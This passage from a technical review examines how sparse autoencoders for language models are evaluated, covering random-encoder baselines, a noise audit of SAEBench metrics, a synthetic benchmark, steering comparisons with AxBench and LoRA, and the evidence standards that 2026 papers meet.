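where $u$ can be any unit vector at right angles to $d_0$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, with any given concept. By choosing $u$ well, training can raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary concept, which is correct, but a latent at 0.6 is a long way from random. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

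The experiment still shows why absolute scores can mislead. With a random encoder, the best single latent scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Its margin over guessing was more than 60% of the trained SAE's. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck, so a reader who saw only the 0.64 might conclude that the SAE had learned the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues called their work a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. If researchers use standard metrics to argue that a new SAE has learned meaningful features, Korznikov and colleagues asked them to train the three baselines on the same data, run the same metrics on them, repeat with several seeds where feasible, and report the gap for each metric. In their setup, this means three extra training runs of about 12 hours each on one graphics card. This demand differs from both earlier ones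 because beating a random control shows that training mattered, but the SAE may still be useless for a practical task or do worse at it than a linear probe.

### Noise in SAEBench

In May 2026, David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, published an audit of six of its metrics. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models. He first checked for noise by running each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs came from the test.

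The spread shows how far apart two SAEs must score before one run of each can separate them. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, so he replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the value from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

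$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes one concept's latents and checks that similar concepts remain. With 50 latents deleted, $s$ was 0.021, so the minimum reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.021$, or 0.083. The SAE's average score was only 0.094, so a rival would have to score nearly twice as high to count as better.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
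|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. By the same method, it is $2.27s$ with three runs and $1.46s$ with five, or 0.048 and 0.031 for TPP. (Chanin gives multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.0, which are smaller than his formula produces.) The noise also varies between SAEs by up to a factor of two, so he recommended treating the table as a rule of thumb.

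Korznikov and colleagues evaluated the frozen baselines with the original probing test, where the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart. They averaged three seeds, but a near-tie on such a noisy test is still weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

### Scores that fall during training

For his second check, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs and scored them at intervals. The first group had four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. The second had four slightly different Matryoshka designs, each trained three times, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face.

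With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would suggest that training makes SAEs worse. With only 10 latents deleted, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Falling scores do not prove that a metric is broken, since training could in principle make an SAE worse at keeping two concepts apart, but few people would choose a half-trained SAE because it scored higher.

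The more practical problem was telling similar SAEs apart. Of 34 metrics and settings, only seven separated the Matryoshka designs better than chance. Four of these were the old reconstruction scores, and the others were the RAVEL score in the table and probing on 113 datasets with one or five latents. On many of the rest, including SCR with 10 latents, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs, so the winner reported by a team that trained each design only once would have depended mostly on luck.

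Reconstruction error gave the clearest separation of any measure. That precision helps explain why laboratories found it so convenient to optimise. Researchers had turned away from it because it does not track usefulness, and that objection still holds.

### SynthSAEBench

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin's third check needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate. He used a benchmark of his own, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had described in *SynthSAEBench*. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, which the benchmark calls features. The toy data of Korznikov and colleagues had independent features, whereas these have some of the structure that researchers expect in language:

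- 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.
- The other 5,504 features stand alone.
- A few features are active often and most are rare.

A hypothetical tree might have "animal" at the top, with "dog" and "cat" below it. This kind of arrangement encourages absorption.

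Because the features are known, the benchmark can measure the dictionary directly. One score pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $f_{\pi(j)}$, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the best total, and averages the similarity over all $K$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \left|\cos\big(w_j, f_{\pi(j)}\big)\right|$$

A second score uses F1 to measure whether latents fire when the features do.

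Critics of earlier toy models had objected that results on them might not carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answered that the benchmark is a lower bound, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of directions is very unlikely to work on a real model, where that may be only roughly true. Their data also reproduced several problems known from language models, including good reconstruction with poor latents. One design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

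Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark. TopK again recovered features best. Matryoshka, the most successful design in SAEBench, scored worst on a similar measure of recovery. But TopK had no comparable advantage over its frozen versions on Gemma, so success on synthetic data may not predict success on a language model.

For the audit, Chanin built synthetic versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests. He applied them to 35 trained SAEs and to a perfect one built from the true features. He could not include RAVEL, which requires a real model to edit, or autointerp, which requires real text. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and dictionary quality. It is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if better SAEs tend to score lower.

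| Test | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

TPP's correlation looked better with 500 latents, but it was even higher, at 0.71, on rare features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent, where a valid test should show no relationship. SCR had a fairly high correlation of 0.65 in its usual setting, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored the perfect SAE. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, SCR's correlation in that setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

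Chanin did not find a single cause for these failures, but the design of the two tests suggests some possible causes. Each test uses only two datasets. TPP's score with few deletions is a small difference between two small effects, so noise can easily obscure it. Both tests also depend on how their internal probes were trained. In the synthetic version of SCR, training those probes on batches of 64 examples instead of 16 substantially weakened the correlation with quality.

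The best metric overall was the probing test on 113 datasets, which came from Kantamneni et al. It averages over more datasets than SAEBench's original five, and it chooses the strength of each classifier's sparsity penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it. If each dataset contributed independent noise, going from 5 to 113 would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or nearly five. The actual standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001 with one latent, but only from 0.003 to 0.002 with five.

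The synthetic check supports sparse probing in principle, but it did not test the 113 datasets themselves. Nearly every trained SAE in that check scored above 99% with 16 latents, even though the SAEs' dictionaries differed considerably in quality. Probing also cannot detect a shuffled decoder, so it cannot predict whether latents will work for steering.

The audit weakens one of SAEBench's best-known conclusions. Matryoshka SAEs had come first or nearly first on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. The other three were the original probing test, RAVEL, and absorption, which Chanin did not audit. Most of his checks used one layer of one model, and he wrote both the audit and the synthetic benchmark behind its strongest evidence. But anyone can repeat the noise check, which doesn't depend on a theory about true features.

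### Better latents for steering

Chanin left AxBench out of his audit because it is a general test of steering. Its critics had a different complaint, that it had used SAEs badly. Arad and colleagues had shown in 2025 that discarding latents with little effect on the output greatly raises the steering score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed another filter. They amplify each latent and measure the change in the model's confidence, which they define from the probabilities $p_j$ of the $k$ likeliest next tokens:

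$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They keep the latents that change $C_k$ most, in either direction. Across three models, this filter gave steering scores 52.5% higher on average than Arad and colleagues' filter.

The same study also tested whether autointerp scores can be used as a proxy for steering ability. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models, and compared how autointerp and AxBench ranked them. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship disappeared after the researchers selected the best latents for steering.

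### Human labels and a near-tie with fine-tuning

The most ambitious rebuttal came from Jørgensen and Hansen, who blamed the labels. Instead of AxBench's machine-written descriptions, they used tags that people had put on their own posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. Their method has four steps:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a latent fires.
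2. Treat the latent as predicting a tag when that share exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold that works best.
3. Score every pairing of a latent and a tag by F1, adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that do badly on the test of Arad and colleagues, then keep the 50 best pairs.

They tried 20 steering strengths for each latent on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation so that they never chose and judged a strength on the same examples. With labels from several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to what AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still better.

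Jørgensen and Hansen developed the method on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on another layer and four more forums. They also steered with 100 random latents under their original labels, and got scores about as low as those in AxBench. If they tuned the strength of those latents the same way, as their description suggests, tuning alone cannot explain the improvement.

The comparison with LoRA, however, is unequal. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which tested it on the original list of concepts. The SAE was tested on 50 concepts per forum and layer, chosen because one of its latents matched them well. The new concepts also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too, and LoRA might have improved as well. A fair comparison would train LoRA and the difference-in-means method on the same posts and tune them just as carefully.

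Tuning may be another difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wang and colleagues say it used a strength chosen for each concept. If Wang and colleagues are right, the advantage from tuning was smaller than it seems.

The use of human labels also weakens the older complaint that AxBench compared an unsupervised method with supervised ones. An SAE that needs thousands of tagged posts to find its best latents is not fully unsupervised, even though training its dictionary needs no labels.

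The experiment helps explain why SAEs had done badly. The latents that the method selected steered better than random ones even under their original labels, so part of the gain came from choosing good latents rather than describing them better. The extra filter from Arad and colleagues made only a modest difference. With the new labels, SAE steering put the right concept into a response almost as often as prompting did, so its remaining disadvantage must lie mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. This fits the authors' description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which they thought made it less suitable for products than for research.

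Together, the rebuttals show that AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen latent can do, but they did not overturn its result for prompting, which needs neither an SAE nor a search for good latents.

### Tests for discovery

Peng and colleagues defended SAEs as tools for discovering concepts nobody has specified. AxBench and the probing studies cannot test that use because they all begin with a list of concepts.

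A test of discovery must require the method to produce the hypotheses itself. Using Peng and colleagues' example of headlines and clicks, a researcher could train an SAE, find the latents that differ most between popular and unpopular headlines, turn each into a hypothesis, and check the hypotheses on held-out headlines. The score would be the number of hypotheses that are confirmed, perhaps excluding any that a panel of editors had already suggested.

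The check on new data is essential because an SAE with 16,000 latents gives 16,000 chances to find a pattern. At the usual 5% threshold, about 800 latents would appear to matter even if none did. The same mistake can make a dead salmon appear to have brain activity in an fMRI scan. A partly frozen SAE would be a good control because it would show how many hypotheses come merely from having a large dictionary.

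The argument of Peng and colleagues changes the task on which SAEs should be tested, but SAEs would still need to be compared with baselines on that task. A language model can read a sample of headlines and propose its own explanations, and Rajamanoharan had reported that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs often gave good enough hypotheses.

### Different evidence for different claims

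Much of the disagreement came from people using one kind of result to support another kind of claim. In their October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what evidence each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A latent has a certain meaning | The label fits selected texts that activate it | The label also rules out near misses and tells the latent from similar ones |
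| Latents can detect something | A correlation in the training data | Success on new kinds of data, against methods with the same labels |
| The model itself uses the latent | Behaviour changes after an edit without adequate controls | Controls for reconstruction error and for other routes to the same effect |
| Latents can control the model | A few selected successes | Rivals get equal selection and tuning, and researchers measure side effects |

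AxBench addressed the last row of the table, so it has little bearing on whether latents have meanings. The near-tie with LoRA does not meet the standard in that row, because LoRA did not get equal selection and tuning.

The third row is the hardest to satisfy. The survey describes an edit that combined two parts of an activation, one that tracked a concept but had no influence on the output and one that could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. A latent can therefore be useful for controlling a model without showing how the model works. Conversely, a model sometimes uses a latent but has a backup, so deleting the latent does not change the output.

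In one test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means on raw activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods' best settings used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues did not attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

They agree with the critics on baselines. They recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the target is known, and trying directions in the raw activations before training a dictionary when the goal is control. They consider an SAE more compelling when one set of latents can help answer many questions, help discover something, or do a job more precisely or efficiently than the alternatives.

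### What new papers report

Two papers on improving SAEs show how widely researchers had adopted the new evaluation practices by 2026. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin (2026), replaced the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain an activation. With 524,288 latents, their method scored 0.789 on the 113-dataset probing test, against 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The 0.015 gap is small but well above the 0.004 minimum set in Chanin's audit. On RAVEL, their method beat the best conventional SAE they trained by 0.079.

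Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a fault in the oldest metric, explained variance. In many models a few activation entries are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance. If that direction's share is $w$ and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

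The same direction distorted the choice of important latents. Of the 50 latents whose deletion most harmed GPT-2, 47 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This made the important latents far more consistent, and in Pythia-1.4B it raised the success rate of edits that switch a verb between "is" and "are" from 0% to 37.5%. Average probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

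The table lists these two papers with the year's other work on SAE evaluation. Four papers can illustrate current practice but are too few to show how common it is.

| Work | Tasks | Linear probe or other simpler method | Random control | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Probing, RAVEL | None in the main results | Three partly frozen SAEs | Three seeds at one sparsity level |
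| Vafaii and colleagues | Probing on 113 datasets, RAVEL | None in the main results | None in the main results | Three seeds, five for rival SAEs |
| Delisle and Tan | Probing on four datasets, verb edits | PCA for reconstruction, no linear probe in the main results | Removal of a random direction | Five seeds by default |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering on AxBench | Prompting, and LoRA's earlier score | 100 random latents | None, since they used existing SAEs |

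All four include something beyond reconstruction, and the three that trained SAEs repeated at least some of the training. Comparisons with methods outside the SAE family are rarer, though Barin-Pacela and colleagues included a linear probe in their 2026 study. Vafaii and colleagues claimed only to have built a better SAE, so other SAEs are the natural comparison.
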